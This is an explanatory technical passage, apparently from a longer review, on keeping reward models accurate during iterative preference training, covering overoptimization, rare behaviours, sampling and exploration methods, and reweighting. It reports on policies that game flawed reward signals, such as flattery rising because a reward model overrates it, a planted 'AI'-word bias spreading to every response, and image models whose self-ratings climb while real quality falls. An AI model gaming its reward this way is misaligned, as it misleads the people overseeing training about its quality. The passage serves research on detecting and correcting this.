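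Starting each round from the previous round's policy worked worst. After the policy overoptimized again in round two, its average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. The researchers attribute this to falling *entropy*: the policy's responses had become less varied. Even if a reward model penalizes a bad habit, reinforcement learning can only reinforce better responses that the policy sometimes produces. A policy that restarted each round but sampled old data in the same way kept improving, so the difference came from the policy's starting point in each round.

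Averaging the parameters steadily improved results overall, but did not fix the runs that had overoptimised most. It worked better with the larger reward model, perhaps because the policy had learned fewer bad behaviours.

Restarting discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds and limits how far it can improve within one round. Wolf and colleagues suggest that averaging might match or overtake restarts after more than four rounds, but they did not test this. For now, restarting is the safer choice when a developer suspects that an earlier round went wrong. Their results give less reason to discard a policy that is still working well. Kim's DPO experiments also show that a policy can improve steadily over three to five rounds if the KL penalty is still measured against the original policy.

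### Faults that survive new rounds

New rounds can correct a reward model only if the new responses vary in the relevant way. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a case where the responses did not. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model so that, on some prompts, its good answers repeatedly mentioned "AI" and its bad ones did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's responses. Only the preferred response mentioned "AI" in 41% of the resulting pairs, compared with 0.12% where only the rejected response did.

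When the judge compared answers with similar content, it preferred the version without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But the reward model learned to give higher scores for the word as well as for quality, and reinforcement learning raised the share of responses containing it from 19% to 100%.

Hahm and colleagues then added comparisons from the best policy of each round, pooled all the data and restarted training from the initial model, following the approach that had worked best for Wolf and colleagues. The word spread just as quickly in rounds two and three and more slowly in round four. Training didn't largely suppress it until round five. By then, response quality was also improving more slowly.

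The policy caused the delay. Nearly all its responses mentioned "AI", so most new comparisons had the word on both sides and contained no information about whether the judge preferred it. They only diluted the misleading pairs from round one. The judge could have supplied the missing information by comparing matched answers with and without the word, but the policy's samples rarely provided such pairs.

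This example also shows that pooling keeps misleading comparisons along with useful ones. In a separate test, the bias appeared when only 5% of the pairs in a dataset had a preferred answer that mentioned "AI" and a rejected one that did not. However, the researchers deliberately created the link between the word and quality, and they leave open whether anything as strong arises in ordinary training.

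A policy can also find new errors in the reward model as quickly as judges correct the old ones. Gauthier and colleagues describe a cycle in which the policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates. Judges compare those responses, and retraining on their comparisons corrects the reward model, but by then the policy has moved to other overrated responses. They call it *alignment collapse* when this process fails to reach the policy that people would prefer.

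It occurred in their simulations mainly when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences. The ideal case does not apply there, because Kim and colleagues assume that the reward model can learn the right answer exactly. If no setting of the model's parameters is right everywhere, correcting it in one place can create an error elsewhere, and further rounds may never remove every error.

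Gauthier and colleagues propose a method for choosing responses that lowers a response's score if retraining the reward model on it would probably show that the model had overrated it. One version estimates this from the judge's true preferences, which would rarely be available in practice. The other estimates it from how the reward model changed in its last update.

They tested both versions on a one-billion-parameter Llama model over 500 short training steps. On 817 questions from TruthfulQA, the version with access to the true preferences beat standard training in 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The practical version won 55%, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. These results come from a single training run. The simulated judge was a frozen copy of the original model that favoured text to which it assigned high probability, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the method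 would work with human preferences.

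## Behaviours the generator rarely or never produces

New judgements on the latest policy still leave gaps, because judges can compare only the responses the policy gives, on the prompts developers chose. Suppose the policy shows some behaviour once in 10,000 responses. A round of 1,000 pairs contains 2,000 responses, so the chance of seeing the behaviour at all is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^2,000 ≈ 18%.

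For a 95% chance, developers would need about 30,000 responses, or 15,000 pairs.

| How often the policy shows the behaviour | Expected appearances in 1,000 pairs | Chance of at least one | Responses needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20 | Nearly 100% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 86% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 18% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 3,000,000 |

A single comparison is weak evidence about a rare behaviour. If judges pick the better response 73% of the time, the comparison will favour the worse one 27% of the time. Yet a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 replies will appear about 100 times a day in a product that gives a million replies a day.

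A good behaviour that is rare, such as pointing out a false assumption in the user's question, is hard for the policy to learn because reinforcement learning strengthens only the responses it samples. By the earlier formula for two responses, p × (1 − p) × Δ, improvement starts 2,500 times slower when the better response has a probability of one in 10,000 than when it has a probability of one half.

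A bad behaviour may not appear until new prompts or tools trigger it, as happened when Anthropic gave Claude tools that its safety training had hardly covered. Further training can also make a rare behaviour common, because policy training usually draws many more samples than judges see. Tang and colleagues' online runs generated about 128,000 pairs of responses, so a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 responses would appear about 26 times. If the reward model scores that behaviour one point above the alternatives, the best policy at β = 0.1 produces it about 69% of the time. Judges would notice it in the next round, unless the developers release the model first or that round's prompts don't trigger the behaviour.

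### How training narrows its own data

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for changes that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. Their main example is a content recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by driving away the users whose clicks are hard to predict. Such shift isn't always bad. A collision warning system changes its own data by preventing crashes, which is its purpose.

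In preference training, the policy writes the responses that judges compare next, so some of the reward model's errors are easier to correct than others. If the reward model overrates a behaviour, training makes it more common and judges get many chances to reject it. Training makes an underrated behaviour disappear from the policy's responses, so judges get no chance to prefer it and correct the error.

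Suppose the reference policy gives a useful kind of answer 20% of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores it one point below the alternatives. At β = 0.1, the trained policy gives that answer about once in 88,000 responses. Another 1,000 pairs from this policy have a 2% chance of including it, so the new judgements probably won't correct the error.

Training can remove much of the variety in a model's answers. The developers of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, published a version from each stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 answers to each prompt from these versions on 15 tasks and estimated how many different meanings the answers expressed. The average fell from about 3.4 in the pretrained model to about 1.8 in the final models.

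The next table shows where two lines of models lost variety in meaning, in percentage points of the pretrained model's diversity.

| Line of models | Training on written examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Preference training, here DPO, caused only part of the loss of variety. The Think models lost most of theirs earlier, when they learned from examples written by just two other models. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety. Preference collection may therefore begin with a policy that has already lost much of its variety. Using a different measure, *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found a decline at every stage of the earlier OLMo 2 7B, including DPO.

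Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, which are not worth preserving, so Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, compared with 38% on a set of short programming problems.

The loss can also be hard to see. In creative writing, the number of distinct meanings fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, although an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. A judge who compares two stories at a time has little reason to notice that the model keeps writing similar ones. The Think models' wording became more varied even as their stories grew more alike in meaning. Sixteen answers per prompt are too few to measure a 1-in-10,000 behaviour, but enough to show that the two responses in an ordinary pair will often differ less than they used to.

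### How many samples it takes to find a rare response

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that sampling from the current policy can fail even with two possible responses. In their example, the reference policy, where training starts, almost always gives the worse response. Online DPO draws both responses in each pair from the current policy, so nearly every pair contains the worse response twice. Training on such a pair doesn't change the policy, because comparing a response with itself gives no information about which of the two possible responses is better.

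They show that, with a fixed chance of failure, online DPO can remain at least an eighth of a point below the best achievable objective for

½ × e^(1/(8β))

comparisons. This is only about 6 comparisons at β = 0.05, but about 260 at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. The difficulty grows as the KL penalty weakens because only a weak penalty makes very rare responses worth using. At β = 0.1, a response that starts at one in a million and deserves a one-point advantage should still reach only about 2%.

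In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) express this in terms of coverage. Let C be the largest ratio, over all responses, of the best policy's probability to the reference policy's. If the best policy gives a response half the time and the reference policy gives it once in 10,000, C is at least 5,000. In the worst case, the number of judgements online DPO needs is at least proportional to the smaller of C and e^(R/β), where R is the range of the rewards.

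A better algorithm can use fewer judgements, but it still has to generate many samples. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with one hidden good response. An algorithm has only three ways to find it: search through possible policies for one that gives that response, which takes exponentially long when there are many features; draw roughly C responses from the reference policy; or get judgements on a large share of all possible responses.

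This is a worst case, and related responses often give better clues. Still, it separates the cost of generating responses from the cost of having people judge them, and developers can trade one against the other. Generating 30,000 responses costs much less than having people read them, so it makes sense to generate many and choose carefully which ones people judge.

### Choosing which pairs people judge

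The most successful method in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* showed judges the two of 16 responses on which its small networks disagreed most. Choosing two responses out of 16 can raise a rare behaviour's share of the judgements by at most a factor of eight. Over 20,000 comparisons, the policy would generate 320,000 responses, and a 1-in-10,000 behaviour would appear in about 32 of them. Random selection would show judges about four of those 32. Selecting by disagreement would show them more only if the networks disagreed about the behaviour rather than sharing the same mistake.

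Foster and colleagues propose SpannerSampling, which searches more widely. It draws many pairs of responses from the reference policy and asks for a judgement on a pair only if the difference between the two responses' features is unlike those already judged. It then samples from a policy that ignores the learned reward wherever the judged pairs provide too little information. The number of judgements depends on the number of features and the desired accuracy, while C affects only the number of samples.

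The guarantee is still far from practical. With rewards between 0 and 1, 16 features, and both β and the permitted error set to 0.1, the formula gives upper limits of about 26,000 judgements and 66 billion × C samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. A real run might need far fewer. The finished policy is also slow to use, because it can need on the order of C draws from the reference policy to produce one response.

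### Rewarding the policy for trying something else

An *optimism bonus* changes the policy instead of the choice of pairs. It favours responses that could be good but that little is known about from the comparisons. If such a response is good, the policy improves, and if it is bad, judges see it and the next update corrects the mistake.

Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, does this with one extra term in online DPO. Each pair contains one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy. After judges compare them, training minimizes

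DPO loss + α × sum of log policy(reference response),

where the sum covers all the reference responses drawn so far and α sets the size of the bonus. The extra term lowers the probability of what the reference policy usually writes, which leaves more probability for other responses. The DPO loss still holds the policy to the judges' preferences.

Xie and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons XPO needs depends on how well the best possible dataset could cover the candidate policies, rather than on how well the reference policy covers them. In the example with two responses, a dataset with equal numbers of each would cover every policy with a density ratio of at most 2, however rare the better response is at first.

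Encouraging unfamiliar responses and keeping a policy near its data can both be right. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* that offline methods discourage unfamiliar responses because no further information about them will arrive, while online methods encourage them in order to collect that information. The argument for encouraging them therefore depends on getting new judgements. If a fixed reward model does all the scoring, a bonus for unfamiliar responses may lead the policy to ones that the reward model overrates.

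Zhang (2026) points out in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many exploration bonuses rely on averages over the current policy's responses. These averages are hard to estimate from limited data, so a policy may abandon a promising kind of response too early. Zhang's method instead uses past comparisons to estimate where uncertainty is high, and it outperformed strong baselines across several benchmarks. Li and Yan (2025) prove in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that some optimistic methods can spend an exponentially long time on comparisons that don't resolve the important uncertainties. They recommend choosing comparisons that reduce uncertainty about the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy.

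XPO's measured benefits are modest. After three rounds of XPO, a version of Llama 3 8B scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval, compared with 27.3% after the same training without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, the figures were 27.2% and 24.9%. Xie and colleagues warn that a different random seed can change such results by three or four points. The benchmarks also measure average quality, so they don't show whether XPO found good behaviours that ordinary sampling would have missed.

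The bonus is easy to add to existing code, but it makes the training problem harder to solve. Foster and colleagues prove that no method that explores only by adjusting ordinary policies of the kind they study can guarantee both few judgements and a reasonable running time.

### Mixing samplers

Developers can also draw responses from somewhere between the current policy and the reference policy, or from beyond the current policy. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, mix two kinds of pair. In one kind, both responses come from the current policy. In the other, the responses come from two different samplers:

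- Sampler A ∝ policy^(3/2) × reference^(−1/2)
- Sampler B ∝ policy^(1/2) × reference^(1/2)

Sampler A exaggerates the changes that training has made. If a response's frequency has risen from one in a million to one in 10,000, sampler A can produce it up to ten times as often as the policy does, so judges may see a growing fault earlier. Sampler B goes part of the way back to the reference policy. If training has reduced a response's frequency from one in 100 to one in 10,000, sampler B produces it at least ten times as often as the policy does, so judges have a better chance of finding and favouring a good answer that the reward model underrated. Neither sampler helps much with a response that is equally rare under the current policy and the reference policy.

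Shi and colleagues also prove that mixing can speed up learning. When the samplers cover every response and the training gradients are exact, the error after T updates is at most 0.611^(2^T − 1), compared with 0.588^T for uniform sampling. After five updates, these bounds are about 0.0000002 and 0.07. However, uniform sampling over every possible response would already solve the problem of rare behaviours, but nobody can do it with a language model.

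The practical version approximates the two samplers by combining the models' next-token predictions. The table shows win rates against the reference policy on test prompts after three rounds.

| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF prompts | Iterative-Prompt prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy for both | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Current policy for both | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| One from each | 78.7% | 82.1% |
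| Mixed samplers | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Switching from the reference policy to the current one produced most of the improvement. Mixing added 2.4 points on one dataset and 0.9 on the other, where results varied by 1.7 points between runs. The same reward model labelled the pairs and judged the final responses, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this evaluation is not enough to establish real quality.

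### Eliciting the behaviour

Changing the prompts can make a much bigger difference than changing the sampler. Suppose a behaviour appears in 10% of responses to one kind of prompt, and that kind makes up one in 1,000 of the prompts developers normally use. Overall, the behaviour appears once in 10,000 responses. If developers write 100 prompts of that kind and collect one pair of responses for each, they can expect about 18 pairs in which one response shows the behaviour and the other doesn't. With ordinary prompts, they would need about 100,000 pairs to get as many.

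It is hard to guess which prompts will elicit a fault. Red-teaming relies on people to find them, and they have to search again when the policy changes. Prompts written to provoke a fault may also differ from those on which it would occur naturally, so the reward model may not learn to penalize it there.

Developers can also tell a model to show the behaviour, remove that instruction, and have judges compare the response with an ordinary one. Meta did something similar when it prompted a model to rewrite its characters' replies. These judgements may be enough for a bad behaviour, since the reward model can learn to penalize it before the policy starts to produce it. If the behaviour is good, the policy also has to learn to produce it, and may need examples.

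Those examples can come from people or other models. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, distinguish *support expansion*, which makes useful behaviours easier for a model to reach, from *policy reshaping*, which improves what it already does. They note that outside responses can expose a model to behaviours it does not yet reliably generate. A fixed design that spreads judgements over all kinds of responses, such as the one Kim and colleagues propose, would do the same if developers could compute it.

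Responses from outside the model seem most useful early in training. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared training on a model's own responses with training on responses from UltraFeedback, using the same preference model to label both. Llama 3 8B Instruct gained 9.5 points on AlpacaEval from its own responses and 3.1 from UltraFeedback. Zephyr 7B, which had learned only from written examples, gained 5.6 points from its own responses and 12.7 from UltraFeedback. But after one round on UltraFeedback, Zephyr gained another 12.5 points from its own responses and only 3.0 from more UltraFeedback. Sun and colleagues infer that a model first needs variety and later benefits more from high-quality responses. They measured overall quality, so the results support this order of training but don't show that it uncovers any particular rare behaviour.

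### When ordinary sampling is enough

All these remedies take extra work, and sampling pairs at random from the current policy is hard to improve on by ordinary measures. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with the same number of actively chosen ones in online DPO, using models of up to 7 billion parameters. Active selection gave no consistent improvement in win rate, even with GPT-5 models as judges, and each cycle of selecting pairs and updating the policy took about 20 times as long.

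Active selection did help Gemma 2B, a fragile model. When Oh and colleagues trained it to be harmless, random selection lowered its average score on general ability tests by about 10 to 12 points, depending on the judge, and the results varied greatly between runs. With active selection, the score hardly changed. They attribute the difference to occasional collapses that active selection avoided.

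Their method first chose the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the pairs with the largest gap between the two responses' implied rewards. A large gap means that the policy already ranks one response well above the other, so the experiment didn't test choosing pairs on which reward models disagree. It also didn't measure rare behaviours. It is good evidence that random pairs are enough to improve a capable small model's average responses.

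Random pairs should also be enough for any behaviour that appears at least once in a few hundred responses to the prompts developers use, since 1,000 pairs will usually contain several examples. A rarer behaviour may still be covered if it shares the relevant features with common ones. For example, judges who have rejected many kinds of insult don't need to see every possible one. When training makes an overrated behaviour more common, the next round will usually expose it.

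Developers have the most reason to seek out examples of a rare behaviour when one failure would be serious, when the behaviour depends on prompts or tools missing from the collection, or when a reward model may have wrongly suppressed a good answer. If a dangerous reply occurs once in a million responses, developers would have to examine about three million ordinary responses for a 95% chance of finding one. Audits of current outputs would need just as many responses unless they use prompts that make the behaviour more likely.

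## Correcting the reward model without new judgements

New judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers have tried to keep reward models accurate using only the comparisons they already have, or those comparisons plus unjudged responses from the latest policy.

### Why more old comparisons are not enough

In the earlier example of confident and correct answers, the old comparisons lacked information that the reward model needed. Training on old comparisons can also fail when they contain that information. If a reward model is too simple to match human preferences on every response, it can only approximate them, and an approximation that is accurate on one policy's responses may be inaccurate on another's.

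In the coverage example, the generator gives responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the new policy gives them with probabilities 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60. Suppose now that their lengths are 0, 1 and 2, and that people like the medium answer best, so B has a reward of 1 and the others 0. The reward model can only multiply length by a weight w, so it can learn that longer is better or that shorter is better, but not that medium is best.

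With unlimited comparisons of the generator's responses, w settles at about 0.85. The best value for the new policy's responses is about −0.12.

| Preference | Share of the generator's pairs | Share of the new policy's pairs | People | Best fit to the generator | Best fit to the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 41% | 8% | 73% | 70% | 47% |
| B over C | 0.6% | 24% | 73% | 30% | 53% |
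| A over C | 1.4% | 24% | 50% | 15% | 56% |

The remaining pairs contain the same response twice. The fit to the generator is good on pairs of A against B, which make up most of the old data, but badly wrong on any pair that includes C.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the general argument. Let L_old be the reward model's average loss on comparisons of the generator's responses, and L_new its average loss on comparisons of the new policy's. With enough old comparisons, training finds the parameters θ_old that minimize L_old. The policy needs θ_new, which minimizes L_new. By definition,

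L_new(θ_old) ≥ L_new(θ_new).

If the reward model could match human preferences exactly, the same parameters would minimize both losses and the two sides would be equal. Otherwise there is usually a gap, and no number of old labels will close it. Statisticians call this *covariate shift* under misspecification, meaning that the inputs change, people's preferences stay the same, and the model can't represent those preferences exactly.

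The size of the gap depends on how flexible the reward model is. A large pretrained model is far more flexible than a model with a single weight on length, which may be one reason Gao and colleagues found less overoptimisation with larger reward models.

### Weighting the old comparisons

*Importance weighting* makes old comparisons count in proportion to how often the new policy would produce them. The weight of a pair is the product of two density ratios:

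weight(A, B) = [new policy(A) / generator(A)] × [new policy(B) / generator(B)].

Each pair's weight is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the generator. The probabilities of the prompt and of the judge's choice are the same in both cases, so they cancel. In the example, A against B gets a weight of 0.29 × 0.69, or about 0.2, while A against C gets about 17 and B against C about 41. Multiplying each pair's loss by its weight makes the average loss on old pairs equal, in expectation, to the average loss on new ones. With enough data, w would move from 0.85 to −0.12 without anyone judging a new response.

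The weights change whenever the policy does, but retraining the reward model after every update would take too long. Ackermann and colleagues therefore work in stages:

1. Train a reward model on comparisons of the starting policy's responses.
2. Train the policy against it for 100,000 samples.
3. Calculate each old pair's weight under the updated policy.
4. Retrain the reward model on the weighted pairs.
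5. Train the policy for another 100,000 samples, measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one.

Steps 3 to 5 can then repeat. The method needs the generator's probability for every response, so it doesn't suit public datasets whose responses came from people or unknown models.

### How little information the weighted pairs may carry

A few heavily weighted pairs can dominate the result, which then depends on how a handful of judges happened to choose. A standard measure of this problem is the *effective sample size*, which, if the weights average one, is the number of pairs divided by the mean of the squared weights.

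For a single response in the example, the mean squared weight is

0.70 × 0.29² + 0.29 × 0.69² + 0.01 × 60² ≈ 36.

A pair's weight is the product of two independent ratios, so its mean square is 36², or about 1,300. By this measure, 1,000 old pairs carry less information than one pair from the new policy.

Nearly all of that loss comes from pairs in which both responses are C, each with a weight of 3,600. Such pairs make up 36% of the new policy's pairs but only one in 10,000 of the generator's, so 1,000 old comparisons probably contain none. If C is one fixed response, comparing it with itself gives no information, so identical pairs can be left out, which raises the effective sample size to about 22. If C is a whole kind of response, such as long answers of varying quality, the missing pairs are the ones most needed for the new policy.

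*Flattening* reduces the noise by raising every weight to a power η between 0 and 1. At η = 1 the correction is complete, and at η = 0 all pairs count equally. With η = 0.5, a weight of 41 becomes 6.4. Flattening also adds bias, because the reward model stays closer to its old fit.

In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights almost completely, using η = 0.001. They also divided by a mixture of the old and new probabilities, so no weight could exceed about 1.002. Weights could fall further than they could rise, but even a pair that had become e^100 times less likely would keep about 90% of its weight.

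### What the experiments show

The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which a gold reward model scored the policy's response higher than the dataset's reference answer. The chat prompts came from AlpacaFarm, without its longest examples.

| Task and policy | Standard reinforcement learning | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
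| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

Three stages improved summaries by 9 to 28 points and chat by about 3. The first row is an average of three runs, and each of the others comes from a single run. The 28-point gain probably overstates the benefit, since standard training did worse with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model than with the one-billion-parameter version. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The whole procedure took 19% longer than standard training.

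The weights are so close to one that they probably contribute little. In a single-run comparison on summaries, standard training scored 59.6%. Moving the reference for the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three. About two thirds of the three-stage gain therefore came without any correction to the reward model. The rest could come from the weights or from retraining alone, because Ackermann and colleagues report no test of retraining on unweighted pairs. Values of η from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4%, with no clear trend.

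A toy problem gives better support for the weights themselves. The policy chose points on a plane, the reward model was a network with only four hidden units, and the full weights were used. Standard training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. With reweighting after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the best possible result in three stages. The toy problem fits the situation the theory describes, because the reward model is too small to be right everywhere and the old data still overlaps with the new policy.

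Weighting the old comparisons can give some human judgements more influence, but it can't provide judgements about responses those comparisons don't include.

### Learning from responses nobody judged

Unjudged samples from the current policy at least include its new behaviours. They don't show which of those behaviours people would prefer, so any method that learns from them has to replace the missing judgements with an assumption.

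*MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt, motivated by the observation that a reward model's scores bunch together as the policy moves away from the original data. The method samples several new responses to each prompt and temporarily adjusts the reward model to spread their scores apart. It then computes the update that would help the adjusted model fit a batch of old comparisons, and applies that update to the original parameters. This gives old comparisons more influence if learning from them also spreads the new scores.

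Dou and colleagues applied this to Llama 2 7B over several rounds. The share of prompts on which people preferred the trained model to the starting model rose in three rounds from 48% to 72% for harmlessness and from 44% to 69% for helpfulness, and in four rounds from 54% to 77% for summaries. After one more round, it fell to 68% for harmlessness, 65% for helpfulness and 69% for summaries. Each test used only 100 prompts, so a four-point drop could be chance, but GPT-4 also recorded a fall on all three tasks. The reward kept rising in the fourth round of dialogue training, so the researchers still needed GPT-4 or people to judge when to stop.

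MetaRM assumes that a reward model that separates responses more widely also distinguishes them better, but the earlier results on reward variance show that this may not be true. In the example of confident and correct answers, MetaRM wouldn't fix the mistake, because every update still comes from old comparisons in which the confident answer is also the correct one.

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, try instead to make the reward model represent new, unjudged responses like those already judged. Their method, DIAL, trains a second output of the reward model, the critic, to distinguish the two sets. At the same time, it trains the underlying language model to represent them so similarly that the critic fails. The reward output learns from the old comparisons, and its preferences should carry over if good new responses are represented like good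 old ones.

Most of the evidence for DIAL concerns changes of language or subject. DIAL raised Gemma 2B's average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when the judged responses were in English and the new ones in Korean, Thai or Chinese, and from 84.5% to 92.0% when judges had labelled only ten safety examples. It also helped when the training data contained a misleading feature. Reward models trained to pick the odd one out from lists of, say, desserts often learned to pick whatever was not a dessert. On other kinds of food they chose correctly only 31.8% of the time, compared with 55.9% with DIAL and 20% by guessing.

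Wu and Choudhury also ran a small test with a drifting policy, using 227 prompts that called for either help or refusal. Some were harmless but sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. After each pass of reinforcement learning, they adapted the reward model to the policy's latest responses. The policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better in a separate evaluation. The task was a favourable case because it had just two main behaviours, which leaves few ways to match them wrongly.

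Matching can go wrong even when the critic cannot distinguish the old data from the new. If the old lists contain fruit with one vegetable and the new ones contain vegetables with one fruit, the model can represent the two foods alike and still learn "not fruit", as Wu and Choudhury acknowledge. Policy training can cause a similar problem by changing the proportion of good answers. If half the old answers were good but only a tenth of the new ones are, the reward model has to represent some flawed new answers as if they were good to make the two sets look alike.

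*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* generates the missing labels automatically. After the policy trains against the current reward model, the old and new policies answer the same prompts, and the method labels the new policy's answer as the better one. It discards a pair if the current reward model scores the old policy's answer higher by more than a set margin, then retrains the reward model on the remaining pairs and the first-round preferences.

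Llama 3 8B Instruct rose from 23.1% to 54.1% on AlpacaEval, compared with 47.2% after three rounds of DPO with a fixed reward model. The reward model's average on RewardBench rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. Nearly all of that gain came from the reasoning category, which includes the mathematics items whose format reveals the answer. The updated reward model also improved a different policy, raising Mistral 7B's result from 42.0% to 46.8%.

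The labels are right as long as training improved the policy, but overoptimisation puts that in doubt. If the old reward model overrates flattery, the new policy will flatter more, and the method will label its answers as better. The filter won't remove these pairs because the old reward model also scores the flattering answers higher. Its scores also determine which version of the policy is kept, so nothing in the loop can detect the error. The method works best when the reward model is already mostly right about the direction of improvement.

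Consensus among sampled replies is another possible substitute for new judgements. Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented a method that samples ten replies to each prompt, groups them by meaning, and treats a reply from the largest group as better than one from any other. The method did worse than standard reinforcement learning in three of the four settings they tried. A policy that has learned a bad behaviour will repeat it, so its most common answer may be the one that most needs correcting.

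### When a model scores itself

Circularity is greatest when a model scores its own outputs and trains on the scores. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, studied this in models that can both generate and interpret images. The model made an image and rated how well it matched the prompt, and reinforcement learning raised that rating. As an outside check, they averaged the scores from three separate models trained on human preferences.

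In one version, the researchers froze the part of the model that gave the ratings. The rank correlation between its ratings and those of the outside judges still fell from 0.76 to 0.18 over 2,000 training steps. The self-rating rose while the score on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, fell by 7.6 points. When people had a preference in a blind comparison, they said the original model's images matched the prompt better 68% of the time.

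The images remained varied and within the range the original model typically produced, but they departed from the prompt in details, such as a white truck that became a van. A KL penalty didn't solve the problem, because settings weak enough to allow learning also allowed quality to decline.

In another version, the generator and the judge shared trainable weights, so training the generator also altered the judge. The GenEval score fell by 9.4 points. This judge also got worse at ranking a fixed set of good and bad images, while the frozen judge's ranking stayed the same.

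Chen and Pan then retrained the judge after every 2,000 steps on the policy's latest images, using the judge's own labels. Agreement with the outside judges recovered briefly after each retraining, but the peak fell from 0.50 after the first to 0.19 after the fourth. These figures come from three training runs.

Independent scores worked much better, even in small amounts. The original model scored 49.5 on GenEval. Training on self-ratings, with the judge frozen after 250 steps, lowered the score to 44.9. When the outside judges rated one image in 16, the score rose to 54.4.

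The study's numbers may not carry over to language models, since both systems it tested were image generators with fewer than four billion parameters. A frozen judge also becomes less accurate with language models, because Tang and colleagues saw their proxy lose accuracy in the same way when a language model moved away from its original data. Self-labelling should also be weak for language models, because a reward model's own labels repeat its mistakes. The damage from shared weights is a risk for language models that judge their own answers while they train, but not for the usual setup with a separate reward model.

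Direct evidence from language models is milder. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* includes a test of Meta-Rewarding, in which a language model judges its own responses. Llama 3 8B Instruct's AlpacaEval score rose from 23.1% to 34.2%, 36.4% and then 37.5% over three rounds. The gains shrank quickly, but the score didn't fall, and three rounds may be too few to show whether it eventually would.

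## How to tell when feedback no longer reaches new behaviours

Old comparisons and a model's own labels can't show what people think of a new behaviour, so developers have to decide when to pay for new judgements. They can check every saved version of the policy for several warning signs using only the models themselves. These signs can show that the policy has changed or that reward models' scores for its outputs are uncertain, but not whether people would dislike the new behaviour. Finding that out takes new judgements, though a few hundred can be enough if developers choose the pairs well.

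### Distance from the judged responses

Most training software already measures KL divergence on samples from the current policy. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 nats for n = 16.

KL divergence is a good measure of how far a single training run has gone, as Gao and colleagues' curves showed, but a value from one method means little for another. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples and reached only 8.4 nats, while most of their reinforcement learning runs ended below 150 nats. KL divergence can also stay small while a few responses move far outside the data.

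Those few responses appear in the tail of the density ratios. Developers can report the share of sampled responses whose ratio exceeds some threshold, such as 1,000. In the earlier example of a policy with one rare response, about 20 of every 2,000 samples would exceed that threshold.

This check needs the generator's probabilities, which are unavailable if people or unknown models wrote the responses. It also gives false alarms on long responses, where small changes in wording multiply into huge ratios, so developers should compare responses of similar length and read the extreme ones. Ackermann and colleagues correct a reward model by using the same ratios to reweight old comparisons, and a low effective sample size after reweighting is another sign of a heavy tail. But they don't use the ratios to decide when the reward model has failed, so using the tail for that purpose has clearer support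 from theory than from experiments.

### Disagreement among reward models

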